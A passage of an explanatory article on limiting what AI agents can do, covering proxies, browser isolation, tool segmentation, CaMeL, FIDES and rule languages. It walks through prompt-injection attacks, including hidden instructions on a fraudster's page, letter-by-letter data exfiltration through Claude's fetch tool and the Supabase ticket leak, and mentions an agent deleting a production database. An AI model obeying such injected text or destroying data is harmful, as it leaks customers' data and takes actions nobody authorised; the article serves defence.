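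A provider's undo feature may also cover less than its customers think. After the PocketOS case, another Railway customer lost a production database to an SQL command that deleted all its tables, and asked for the same recovery PocketOS had received in the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad, 2026). The reply was that Railway could recover a deleted volume but could not reverse a command inside a working database unless the customer had set up backups. It is unclear from the thread whether an agent ran the command, but the same limit would apply if one had.

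Restoring last night's backup to undo a mistake also removes every order placed since then. A log of each change lets the shop restore the database to the minute before the mistake, but someone has to notice the mistake quickly. If an agent has been writing slightly wrong delivery dates for three weeks, a restore that removes all of them also removes three weeks of good data. The shop would instead need to find the agent's changes in the log and correct them one by one, which is a good reason to give the agent a role that no other program uses.

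Restoring a database also can't retrieve data the agent has disclosed, recover money it has paid out, or reverse an order it has placed on a supplier's website, where the shop doesn't control the permissions.

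## Limiting what an agent can do on the web

The shop has no database role to restrict on a courier's or supplier's website, so it can only limit the requests its agent sends. It is surprisingly hard to write a rule that lets the agent read pages but change nothing.

Fetching a page can also send data, because the address can contain it. This is often harmless. In an example from an OpenAI help page, a link to a car search reveals to the search service that the user lives in London. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), if an attacker uses an address to collect data, the user may never notice, because the agent may request the address in the background to load an image or preview a link.

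Some sites also make changes in response to GET requests, so a rule that allows only GET would not block every change. By convention, browsers use GET to retrieve pages and POST to submit things, but unsubscribe links often use GET, and a courier might email customers a link that redirects a parcel to a neighbour. If a customer pastes that link into a ticket, the agent could change the delivery by opening it.

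A logged-in browser also sends each site the cookies that identify its user, so the site treats the agent's clicks as the user's own. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Operator, an earlier browser agent from OpenAI. Text in a public GitHub issue got the agent to look up the user's private email address on another site, where the user was logged in, and send it to the attacker.

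Suppose a customer receives a text message about a delayed parcel and pastes its link into a ticket to ask whether it is genuine. A fraudster runs the page. Hidden text on it tells any agent to open a second address containing the order number and the last four digits of the card, which would make the next fake message more convincing. It also tells the agent to redirect the parcel through the shop's business account with the courier. The controls in this section would have different effects:

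| Control | Order details sent to the fraudster | Parcel redirected |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted sites | Stopped, because the page never opens | Not stopped if the courier's site is on the list |
| Stored copies of pages only | Stopped, because the fraudster receives no request | Stopped, because the agent can't contact the courier |
| Only addresses already known to be public | Stopped, or the user gets a warning | Not what this control is for |
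| Browsing logged out | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Separate lists of sites to read and sites to act on | Stopped if the fraudster's site is on neither list | Stopped if the agent may only read the courier's site |
| Confirmation before purchases and messages | Probably not stopped, because opening a page is neither | Stopped if the system recognises the step as important and the user refuses |

### Allowlists enforced by a proxy

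An egress allowlist is a list of the only network destinations a program may connect to. A proxy outside the sandbox usually enforces it, while the operating system blocks all other outbound connections. When a script needs a page from `track.courier-a.example`, it sends the proxy a connection request, and the proxy connects only if that host is on the list.

In the format that OpenAI uses for Codex, the shop's list might look like this:

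```
[permissions.support.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.support.network.domains]
"track.courier-a.example"  = "allow"
"**.courier-b.example"     = "allow"
"upload.courier-b.example" = "deny"
```

The first rule permits a single host, and the second permits a domain and all its subdomains. The third blocks an upload service within that domain, because denials override permissions. The shop needs these rules because, without them, turning on network access in a profile gives commands full access by default.

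The owner of a permitted domain name could also point it at a machine inside the shop's own network, where an administration page might accept any request from within that network. Codex blocks names that lead to local or private addresses unless the user turns this protection off. The configuration OpenAI published for its own staff appears to turn it off so that Codex can use programs running on the same computer.

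OpenAI's configuration also allows the company's own domains and a Microsoft login page, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. It always blocks `pastebin.com`, where anyone can post text for others to read. Blocking such a site outright makes sense because an engineer in a hurry might otherwise approve it.

Claude Code's built-in proxy checks only the hostname that a program gives it. The rest of a request to an `https` address is encrypted, and the proxy passes it on without reading it, so it can't distinguish a request for a parcel's status from a form containing a list of customers. It also can't confirm that the encrypted request is meant for the host the program named. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to use this to reach sites outside the allowed list, a technique called domain fronting.

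Broad domains are a more ordinary problem. Anthropic gives `github.com` as an example of a permitted domain that can let data out, since a stranger's repositories share a hostname with the developer's own. Any permitted site that accepts uploads carries the same risk if an attacker can read them. Before adding a site, the shop should ask who could read what the agent sends to it. A courier's tracking page is fairly safe because only the courier receives the parcel number, but a public forum where the courier answers questions is not, because anyone can read the posts.

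#### Inspecting encrypted traffic

A proxy can also decrypt the traffic, apply rules to the full address, the type of request and the content, and encrypt it again before sending it on. The shop could allow only GET requests to the courier's tracking pages, which would normally also block the page for redirecting parcels. Anthropic recommends this kind of proxy for users who need stronger guarantees than its built-in proxy provides.

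Inspecting encrypted traffic has drawbacks. Every program in the sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificate, and some won't. Anthropic says that tools written in Go, such as `gh` and `terraform`, may fail to verify certificates in its macOS sandbox. The suggested fix for users with a decrypting proxy is the `enableWeakerNetworkIsolation` setting, which gives up some isolation to allow inspection. The proxy also handles passwords and customer records in readable form, which makes it a more valuable target.

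Even a proxy that inspects all traffic can't always detect a leak. If the agent is allowed to upload code to a repository, the proxy can't easily determine whether that code belongs there or came from a private project.

### Stored pages and known addresses

An allowlist works well for an agent that needs three couriers' websites, but poorly for one that has to research whatever a user asks about. OpenAI says that very strict lists cause frequent warnings, which can train people to click through without thinking. It also warns that many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so checking only the first address can miss the real destination. A proxy that handles all of the agent's traffic reduces this risk because it also checks the new connection that the forwarded request needs.

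Another approach is to avoid contacting live sites. OpenAI restricts its own staff's Codex to cached web search, so the agent reads copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored. An attacker's server receives no request, so any data in the URL doesn't reach it, and opening a link can't change anything on the site.

A stored page can still contain hostile instructions, and the company that runs the cache receives the agent's requests. Stored pages also go out of date, so a cache could supply the courier's rules on damaged parcels but not a parcel's location, which may change several times a day.

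In January 2026 OpenAI described a check that lets an agent use live sites but limits which addresses it can open automatically. A crawler, the kind of program that search engines use to find pages, records public addresses without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. Before the agent opens an address, the system looks for that exact address in the crawler's index. If it finds a match, the address existed independently of the conversation, so it is much less likely to contain the user's private data. Otherwise, the system either tells the agent to try a different site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

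The fraudster's first page might be in the index, but the second address wouldn't be, because it contains an order number and card digits that nobody has published.

OpenAI calls this mechanism Safe Url and has also used it for searches in Deep Research, its research agent. Safe Url can show the user the information that would be sent, which is easier to judge than whether a site is trustworthy.

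OpenAI says the check has a narrow purpose. A page at a well-known address can still mislead the agent or contain instructions for it. The choice of address can also reveal a little to the site's operator, even if the address contains nothing private. The check also causes trouble for legitimate private pages. Some websites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and users then have to confirm every link to those sites. Parcel tracking pages would probably cause similar trouble because each address contains a parcel number.

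The shop can avoid most of this by not letting the model write web addresses. A tool called `track_parcel` could take the courier's name and the parcel number from the order and build the address in ordinary code. The agent could then tell the customer where the parcel really is without opening the link. However, the agent couldn't look at a photo of a broken item on a photo-sharing site, so the shop would have to accept photos as attachments.

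### Browser agents and logged-in accounts

Many websites have no interface for programs, so an agent has to use their ordinary pages. A browser agent uses them much as a person would, by viewing the page, clicking and typing.

Browsers normally separate sites through the same-origin policy. An origin is an address's scheme (such as `https`), hostname and port number, and a script from one origin can't read a page from another. A malicious site in one tab therefore can't read a bank statement open in another. A browser agent can undermine this separation because it can read a page on one site and type its contents into a page on another.

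An agent can carry private information from one site to another even without an attacker. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, give the example of a page that displays part of another site in a frame. If the user asks the agent to summarise the page in a text box, the summary may include private information from the frame. An attacker can also put instructions on a page that tell the agent to write down something it read earlier. The researchers tested five browsers and six models and found violations both with and without an attacker.

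Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven products in January and February 2026. They stole data from another site through ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions for the same attack, so an attacker would only have needed a working prompt injection. The assistants in Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger security but could do less.

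OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. That is a common standard for bug reports, but it treats the model's resistance to injection as part of the barrier between sites, and that resistance is less certain than anything the same-origin policy relies on.

#### Separate profiles

The simplest protection is to keep the agent logged out. Each browser profile has its own cookies, history and saved passwords, so an agent in a new profile has no access to the user's accounts. The courier's site would treat it like any other visitor and would not let it redirect a parcel from the shop's account. A logged-out agent can still leak information it got from its other tools.

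Developers can easily give up this protection for convenience. Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* explains how to attach an agent to the Chrome browser a developer is already using, so that the agent can reach things a sandboxed session can't. The developer turns on remote debugging and clicks "Allow" in Chrome's permission prompt.

If a job requires a login, the agent can use a browser profile that is logged in to only one site, through an account with few rights. For example, a shop might give its agent a courier account that can view parcels but not redirect them. The courier's site would then reject any attempt to redirect a parcel, just as a database rejects an update from a read-only role. However, many websites offer only one type of account.

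In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a cloud browser for ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks. Voorhees (2026) reports in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* that the agent can use sites that require a login without the model receiving the credentials. Like a proxy that adds keys to requests, this hides the credentials but presumably doesn't stop the agent from misusing the account.

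OpenAI also offers the opposite arrangement, in which the agent works in the user's own browser. Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026, but its main abilities have moved to the ChatGPT extension for Chrome. Since October, the extension has been able to send messages and fill in forms on sites where the user is already signed in, such as Gmail and Salesforce, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*.

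*ChatGPT takes control of your Chrome tabs and abandons its own browser* (Entrevue, 2026) reports that the controls in ChatGPT's Chrome extension include approval for each site, lists of allowed and blocked sites, and a permission request before it reads the browsing history. Site approval is a fairly coarse control, because a user who approves Gmail so that the agent can find a receipt also exposes the agent to every email that strangers have sent them.

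### Chrome's separation of reading and acting

Google's design for Chrome tries to limit an agent that has access to the user's accounts. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of origins that Chrome would track in each session. The agent can read pages from read-only origins, and can also click and type on read-writable ones. An agent asked to find out where a parcel is would only need to read the courier's site, so the site would be read-only and the agent could not press the button that redirects the parcel.

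When the agent tries to use a new site, a separate component, the gating function, checks whether the site is relevant to the user's task. The gating function never receives content from the web, so a malicious page can't directly influence it. When Chrome passes a page to the model, it also leaves out any frame, such as an advert, that comes from an unapproved origin. A fixed check, much like OpenAI's, allows an address the model writes itself only if that address is already known to be public.

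Relevance can be hard to judge. If a customer asks whether a link to a fraudster's site is genuine, the site could well count as relevant to the task. The agent might then read the page, although the restriction on addresses should still make it difficult to send the order details to the fraudster.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the agent proposes and can veto it. It sees only a description of the action and not the web page, which protects it from injection but gives it less context. Chrome also asks the user to confirm three kinds of step:

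- visiting a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services
- signing in with a password that Google's password manager has stored
- completing a purchase, sending a message or doing something else with serious consequences

The check for sensitive sites is a fixed rule. The check for serious actions is less dependable because Chrome has to recognise that an action is serious, and Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause".

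Parker says that Chrome's first version of the design tracked only the read-writable set, so it couldn't yet fully separate reading from acting. This may partly explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found the preconditions for an attack in Chrome soon afterwards.

Google launched auto browse, a Chrome feature that carries out tasks on websites, in the United States in January 2026. It pauses before purchases and social media posts, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips*. By October it was available to paying subscribers in India, where it still required approval for sensitive actions and came with a warning about prompt injection, according to Kanchwala's *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* (2026). In November Google proposed restricted sessions in which agents would need permission to navigate, click or run scripts, according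 to Qué!'s *Google le pone correa a los agentes IA de Chrome* (2026).

#### Tracking where data came from

Chrome's sets determine which sites an agent can use, but a task may need two sites whose data should stay apart. Wang and colleagues built a finer control called SOPGuard. It labels everything the agent reads with its origin and applies the same labels to whatever the model writes from that data. If the agent tries to enter labeled text on a site with a different origin, SOPGuard stops and prompts the user.

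On the researchers' own benchmark, SOPGuard reduced the rate of violations to zero. It slowed the browser by about 2% to 6% and had no statistically significant effect on how well the agent completed its tasks. But only transfers that the user didn't authorise count as violations, and many useful jobs involve moving data between sites. Someone who asks an agent to copy a delivery address from an email into a shop's order form would have to approve that transfer, so the control still depends partly on the user's attention.

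### Rules for requests instead of clicks

Separating sites also doesn't help when the danger comes from within one site. GitHub, for instance, contains both a user's private projects and comments from strangers. Meng and colleagues criticise Chrome's design because it gives permission to read or write on a whole site, so it can't let an agent post a comment without also letting it delete a project.

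Writing rules for individual clicks doesn't work well either. A click at the same point on the screen might open an email or delete it, depending on the page. An agent can also reach the same page in several ways. In an early experiment, the researchers blocked an agent from going directly to Hacker News, so it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

Their sandbox, ceLLMate, is a Chrome extension that instead checks the requests a page sends to its server. However the agent presses the button to place an order, the resulting request goes to much the same address. The website's developers list the important requests in an "agent sitemap" and describe what each one does. A courier's sitemap, and the shop's rules for checking on a parcel, might look like this:

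| Request | Meaning | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `GET /track/*` | View a parcel | Allow |
| `GET /neighbour/*` | Leave a parcel with a neighbour | Refuse |
| `POST /parcels/*/redirect` | Send a parcel to a new address | Refuse |

In the second row, the sitemap identifies the request by what it does, which is an advantage over a rule that allows every GET request. Rules can also have conditions, such as a maximum purchase of $50. ceLLMate can count purchases as well, because an agent could otherwise stay within that limit and still buy two baskets for $49 each.

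Before a task begins, a language model reads the user's instruction and selects the narrowest set of existing rules that would allow the task. It doesn't see any web pages at this stage, so hostile text on a page can't affect the selection. The user then confirms the rules, and they stay fixed until the user changes them.

Meng and colleagues tested this selection on 209 tasks for shopping, travel and code-hosting sites. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each chose exactly the right rules in at least 94% of the tasks of each type. They were less reliable when they also had to fill in details such as spending limits. Of the 32 shopping tasks that required such details, the models got between 26 and 31 entirely right. Some mistakes only prevented the agent from finishing, but others gave it more access than it needed.

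To test the blocking itself, the researchers wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent on GitLab. The scripts tried to steal access tokens, delete projects or give an attacker access, while the user had only asked the agent to comment on an issue or upvote it. ceLLMate blocked all 12. This is a stricter test than one that relies on prompt injections, which often fail to hijack the model. However, the result is unsurprising because every script needed an action that the rules didn't allow.

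ceLLMate added little delay. A series of GitLab pages took 13.93 seconds to load without it, 14.94 seconds (7.25% longer) with a sitemap of 100 entries, and 16.02 seconds (15% longer) with 300. Users would probably not notice the added time because the model usually takes longer than that to respond.

The bigger obstacle is that websites have to write and update these sitemaps. Meng and colleagues compare the work to writing documentation for developers and expect websites to do it to protect their users. That seems optimistic for sites that would prefer to keep agents out. If a sitemap leaves out an important request, the user gets no extra protection against it. ceLLMate also doesn't check WebSockets, long-lasting connections that many sites use for live updates.

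ceLLMate also cannot prevent an agent from misusing an action that the rules allow. For example, an agent allowed to comment on a GitLab issue can include a password it read in a private project, and ceLLMate will let the comment through.

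## Separating tools so that no component holds a dangerous combination

That leak takes two steps, reading a private project and posting a comment, and the rules allow both. Checking each action separately can easily miss harm that comes from the sequence.

Ayush Paul found a way to extract private data through Claude's chat application, described in Willison's collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. Claude's page-fetching tool would open an address only if the user had entered it, a search had returned it, or it appeared on a page Claude had already fetched. This prevented an attacker from getting Claude to write private data into a new address. Paul instead built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following links one at a time. Each request passed the check, but together they gave the site's operator the user's name,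 home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

Developers can close such gaps one by one as people find them, or they can use tool segmentation, which divides tools among separate components so that each holds only the tools its job needs. If Claude had opened Paul's pages in a component that had no information about the user, it would have had no user information to spell out.

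### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, for example, let agents email the user's own inbox without approval. According to Willison, such an email could contain an image hosted on an attacker's site, and opening the email sent that site a request with private data in the URL. A single product can also meet all three conditions. GitHub's MCP server could read private repositories, read public issues that anyone can write, and create pull requests that strangers can see.

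Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea by recommending that an agent have no more than two of three properties in one session, at least until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. A new session starts with an empty conversation.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Exposure to untrusted content | [A] Processing untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | Private data | [B] Sensitive systems or private data |
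| Effect | Communicating externally | [C] Changing state or communicating externally |
| Harm in view | Theft of data | Theft of data and harmful actions |
| If an agent has all three | Remove one | Remove one, or have a person or another reliable check supervise the agent |

The support agent has all three under either definition, because it reads strangers' tickets, looks up orders and sends email.

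For example, Meta describes three ways an email assistant could comply. It could read messages only from trusted senders, work without any sensitive data, or send mail only when the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. Meta also allows an agent to change which two properties it has partway through a session. It might browse the web first, then gain access to internal systems once it can no longer communicate. The change has to be one-way because a malicious instruction from the web stays in the conversation.

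The main difference between the two ideas is that Meta's also covers changes of state. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed this because his own conditions describe only theft, and an injected instruction can do other damage. But he soon objected that Meta's diagram marks untrusted input plus the ability to change state as safe, when that pair can be harmful even without private data. For example, if the shop had an agent that read tickets and updated a public help page, a malicious ticket could get it to publish a fraudster's phone number as the shop's own.

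Meta's categories are also open to interpretation. An agent that reads tickets and pays refunds but can't see orders has two properties if "sensitive" means only customer data, and three if it also includes the payment system. The shop should count the payment system as sensitive.

Neither idea protects against an agent that causes harm without an attacker. Meta lists mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems its rule doesn't solve. An agent with no untrusted input can follow the rule and still delete a production database, so separating tools supplements least privilege but can't replace it.

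### The Supabase case

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases and provides an MCP server that lets agents work with them. In 2025, researchers at General Analysis showed that instructions in a customer's support ticket could make an agent leak data through that server. When a developer asked the coding agent Cursor to list recent tickets, Cursor could read the instructions, copy secret access tokens from another table and add them to the ticket in a reply the customer could see. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) stated that no customer had reported a leak of this kind.

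Read-only access would have stopped this version of the attack, because the agent had to write the reply, so Willison counts it as removing one of the three conditions. But the agent could still have read the tokens, and a coding agent usually has other tools. If it could also fetch a web page, or if the editor loaded images from addresses the model wrote, the tokens could have leaked that way. Read-only mode stops one server from sending data but doesn't restrict the rest of the agent. Supabase wrote that prompt injection was still its number one concern in this mode.

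Supabase had already tried to make the model more resistant to injected commands. Its server wraps query results in a warning not to follow commands inside them, and the company tested this warning on weaker models, which are easier to fool. It also experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it, and now advises developers never to connect agents directly to production data.

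The server also has three restrictions that don't depend on the model:

- Read-only mode runs every query as a read-only PostgreSQL user and, according to Supabase, switches off 11 other tools, including those that deploy code or merge database branches.
- Project scoping limits the agent to one project and removes the tools that manage the account.
- Feature groups let the developer choose which sets of tools the agent receives.

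These restrictions are settings in the server's web address. Supabase's dashboard fills them in, but a developer who types the plain address gets a server that can write and can access every project in the organization. The setup example on the project's GitHub page uses the plain address. Supabase said in September 2025 that it was working on access tokens limited to particular tools and data. In later documentation, it still tells developers who register an application by hand to grant write access to every scope. It calls all the scopes "required" for now and promises finer ones in future.

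None of this separates the ticket from the secrets while the agent can access both. A commenter on Hacker News proposed using one model conversation to read tickets and another to run SQL, with ordinary code between them to enforce the rules. Cursor couldn't do this because it had only one conversation.

Tansive, an early-stage project for controlling agents' tools, tried a split by role instead. In its demonstration, a session in the operations role can read the tokens but can't query tables that contain users' text. This blocks injection through those tables, but Tansive overstates the result when it says the split eliminates the injection risk for that role, since hostile text can also arrive through a log or a web page.

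### Splitting the support agent in two

The shop can apply the commenter's idea by replacing its support agent with a reader and an actor. The reader is a model with no tools. The harness fetches the ticket, and any courier's page that the ticket calls for, and gives the reader the text. The reader fills in a form:

```
order:     one of this customer's order numbers
problem:   damaged | late | missing | question | other
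request:   refund | replacement | information
tracking:  in transit | delivered | returned | unknown
```

The harness checks that every field contains a permitted value and then passes the form to the actor. The actor can query orders, send email and issue refunds, but it never receives the ticket or the page.

| Component | Untrusted text | Private data | Can send data or change things |
|---|---|---|---|
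| Reader | Yes | The ticket and page in hand | No |
| Actor | No, only checked fields | Customers' orders | Yes |

The malicious ticket asks staff to email the last hundred orders to an outside address. Even if the reader tries to comply, it can't access any orders or send email. The form also has no field for an address or a command. For any one order, there are 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 ways to fill in the form, which is about 5.9 bits, less than a single keyboard character carries, so an attacker can't fit an instruction into it.

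The protection depends on the form staying this narrow. A developer might well add a `summary` field to help the actor write a better reply, but the attacker's words could then pass through it. Tickets marked "other" should go to a person for the same reason.

Hostile text can also reach the actor through the database, because customers write their own names and delivery notes. In the Supabase case, the instructions were in a database table. The actor's view of the orders should therefore leave out delivery notes, and ordinary code should put the customer's name in the email. The shop also needs to start a new reader for each ticket, or one customer's text will still be in the conversation when the next ticket arrives.

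### False values in permitted fields

A malicious ticket can still make the reader choose the wrong value. If the reader reports "damaged" for an item that arrived intact, the actor may pay a refund. This adds little risk, because the customer could have lied in the ticket anyway. A false value caused by someone other than the customer is worse. For example, a hostile page could make the reader report "delivered" for a lost parcel, and the actor would then refuse an honest customer a refund.

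The more a field can express, the more harm an attacker can do through it. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a competition in which agents attacked and defended other agents in 21 scenarios. The 1,433 winning attacks included some that got an expense agent to accept a fake approval from a vice president and some that multiplied an industrial order by 50. Checking data types would not have caught either, because `approved: true` and `quantity: 500` are valid values even when they are false. Lambda sells AI computing services, but the examples are easy to understand without trusting its wider conclusions.

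The shop should therefore leave out any field it can fill from its own records, such as the price or the customer's email address. For a field it can't fill itself, such as `problem`, the refund cap limits the loss from each false claim, and the shop can look for customers who make many of them.

The split also makes replies less personal. The actor is told that something arrived damaged, but not that it was a wedding present. The shop could let the reader write the apology and have the harness insert it without showing it to the actor. But if a fraudster's page has taken over the reader, the shop might email the fraudster's link to the customer. To prevent this, the shop would have to remove links from the text or use fixed templates.

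### Isolating each tool and each application

Another way to separate tools is to run each one in its own sandbox. The support agent's Python process would have no network connection, its email tool could connect only to the mail server, and its database tool only to the database. Each would have its own credentials. A malicious package in the Python sandbox then couldn't find the mail password, and a flaw in the email tool wouldn't expose the orders.

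This matters most when strangers write the tools. OpenClaw users can install third-party skills, which are packages of instructions that may include programs. Pirch and colleagues report that the security service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026.

Separate sandboxes don't isolate the data, because the model can carry it from one tool to another. When the database tool returns an order, the harness puts it into the conversation, and the model can copy it into the next email. Pirch and colleagues compare such a shared conversation to an operating system that lets programs share memory.

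IsolateGPT, a research system from 2024, isolates whole applications, giving each its own model conversation, memory and tools. A central hub receives the user's request and chooses which application handles it. If a travel application needs something from the calendar, it sends a structured message through the hub, and the user can refuse the exchange. A malicious travel application therefore can't quietly read the calendar.

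IsolateGPT can still fail when it permits an exchange between applications. The calendar may return an event whose description contains hostile text, and the user may approve a request without understanding what it will reveal. IsolateGPT also needs extra model calls for tasks that involve several applications. It works best when applications have little to do with each other, but the shop's tools are closely connected, since one refund needs the ticket, the order and the payment system.

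### Privileged and quarantined models

The reader and actor are a simple version of a more general design with a privileged model and a quarantined model. The privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads that text and has no tools.

The general design is more flexible than a fixed form because the privileged model can handle text without reading it. The harness stores the quarantined model's output under a name such as `$summary_1`. The privileged model can then call a tool to add `$summary_1` to the customer's file, and the harness substitutes the text when it runs the tool.

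Hiding the text protects the privileged model from instructions, but the harness must also track where each value came from. If `$address_1` came from a malicious ticket and the privileged model sends an order confirmation to it, the attacker gets the data without giving the model any instructions.

CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning) is a Google DeepMind system that adds this missing information. Willison wrote in 2025 that progress against prompt injection had been alarmingly slow until CaMeL. Supabase recommends it to companies that run both the model and the tools.

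In CaMeL the privileged model turns the user's request into a program before anything untrusted arrives. For a damaged order, the program might look like this:

```
ticket  = read_ticket()
problem = ask_quarantined("What is wrong?", ticket, PROBLEMS)
order   = query_orders(ticket.order_id)
if problem == "damaged":
    issue_refund(order.id, order.price)
send_email(order.email, reply_for(problem))
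```

A special interpreter runs the program line by line and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Here `problem` comes from the ticket, while `order.email` comes from the shop's records. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments against written policies. One policy might allow email containing order details to go only to an address from the shop's records. Another might block a refund unless the order belongs to the person who wrote the ticket. That check matters here because `order_id` comes from the ticket.

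A hostile ticket can change the value of `problem`, but it can't add a line to the program. It can still influence which branch of the `if` runs, so a false claim of damage works just as it does with the form.

The drawback is that the privileged model has to plan without knowing what the ticket contains. If the customer asks about two orders and a gift card, the program may lack the necessary steps. Someone also has to write the policies, and overly strict ones will block useful work or lead to constant questions for the user.

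### Labels in Microsoft's FIDES

FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers, tracks data in a similar way but keeps the ordinary agent loop, so the model can choose its next step after seeing the previous result. Each piece of data has two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it.

When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more cautious label of each kind. It is untrusted if either piece is untrusted, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result:

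| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's order | Yes | Ana and shop staff |
| Ben's ticket | No | Ben and shop staff |
| A message that uses both | No | Shop staff |

The harness can therefore block that message to Ben, whatever reason the model gives for sending it. It doesn't need to detect an attack, and it would also stop a leak caused by a mix-up between customers.

A label on the whole conversation would soon become useless, though. Once the model had read one ticket, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted, and a policy that requires trusted input for refunds would block them all. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables that the model can use without reading. When a decision depends on the contents, a quarantined model can answer a narrow question about them, such as whether the customer wants a refund. The answer may be wrong, but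 it can't carry instructions because it is limited to yes or no.

SOPGuard, the browser control that labels data by website, relies on the same principle. All these systems depend on correct labels. If a developer marks the whole orders database as trusted, FIDES will treat a customer's delivery note as trusted too.

### Test results and stronger attacks

CaMeL and FIDES were both tested in 2025 on AgentDojo, the benchmark on which AgentWarden barely reduced the success of attacks. An agent protected by CaMeL completed somewhat fewer tasks than an unprotected one. Those completion rates are probably out of date, since newer models should write better plans. The security doesn't depend on the model in the same way, because a policy can refuse a bank transfer on the grounds that the account number came from a stranger's email. AgentWarden lacked that information about where the data came from.

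*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) more recently tested whether such restrictions make an agent perform worse. In LACUNA, the model writes short programs in Scala, a programming language, and a compiler checks each program before any of it runs. The program can use only the tools and data that the surrounding code gives it. An optional check also controls where data may flow.

The compiler accepts or rejects each program as a whole. In one of the researchers' examples, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program needs a number. LACUNA rejects the code and the balance stays at 100, whereas an ordinary script would have changed it before failing. The model gets the compiler's error message and can try again.

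LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 tasks across four domains of τ²-bench, a test that simulates customer service, about as many as the baseline agent. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the programs, and the agent needed an average of 0.7 retries per question. These results are encouraging for the shop's kind of work, but they measure task completion, not resistance to attacks. A hijacked model can still misuse any tool that the surrounding code gives it.

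A study of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (attempts by a user to get past a model's safety training) makes designs like these look more attractive. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. When Nasr, Carlini and colleagues let attackers adjust their attempts after seeing the results, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them. Human attackers in a competition with 500 participants defeated all 12. According to Willison, this means fixed lists of attacks are almost useless for testing a defence.

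More recent results suggest that models and their monitors have improved a great deal. In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 injection scenarios against three current Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If that result held against every attacker, separating tools would matter much less.

Willison wants more independent confirmation and describes an attack he thinks auto mode couldn't stop. A package's instructions could tell the agent to use a particular program to download model files before running the tests, and that program could secretly send out all the data it can find. The command would look like ordinary setup. A sandbox without private data or an open network would make the program harmless, even if the model didn't flag it. The 720 attempts are good evidence about the scenarios they covered, but a company with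 a lot to lose would be unwise to give up separation because of them.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Systems such as CaMeL have to label every value. AWS's Strands Box, released in October 2026, uses a simpler signal, the agent's past actions. Its rules can refer to the history that its checkpoints share.

The rules are written in Dogwood, a language that AWS released in August. InfoQ (2026) describes it as a way to specify what a sequence of calls may do in combination. In examples that Help Net Security reports, one rule allows an agent to publish code with `git push` only after the tests have passed. Another lets an agent that responds to technical incidents post to Slack up to three times in ten minutes. If the agent tries a fourth time, it gets an error that names the rule, so it can wait instead of looking for a workaround.

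The shop could enforce Meta's one-way switch with a rule that blocks web requests once the agent has read a customer's order. This is much simpler than tracking values, but less precise. The rule would block a harmless parcel lookup as well as a leak, because it checks only whether the agent has read an order, not whether the request contains data from it. To allow the lookup, the shop would have to exempt the couriers' sites or have the agent check the parcel before reading the order.

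Dividing the work between agents creates a further difficulty, because if the agent that reads the order hands it to another agent with a separate history, the second agent's record contains nothing suspicious. According to InfoQ, AWS plans to add policies for systems with several agents, including how they hand over work. Current rules cover what must not happen, and AWS also plans to add rules for what must eventually happen, such as a confirmation after every refund.

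The drawback is that the rules hold only if a large amount of complex code works correctly. AWS wrote this code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and tested it with large numbers of unusual inputs. The shop's reader and actor need only a short program that checks four fields, which a developer could review in an afternoon.

Dogwood rules can also be hard to read and write, as Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges. He says leading coding agents write them well, and AWS provides instructions to help the agents. But someone who can read the rule still has to confirm that it means what the shop intended. Strands Box is still a developer preview, so there is little experience of how people manage these rules over time.

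### Whether separation makes agents less useful

People like general agents because one assistant can read a message, look something up and act on it without anyone planning the steps in advance. Separating tools takes away some of this freedom. Willison points out that MCP encourages users to mix tools from different sources, and every additional tool makes a dangerous combination more likely. Meta accepts that some popular uses will be hard to fit into its rule, such as background processes where asking a person for approval would be disruptive.

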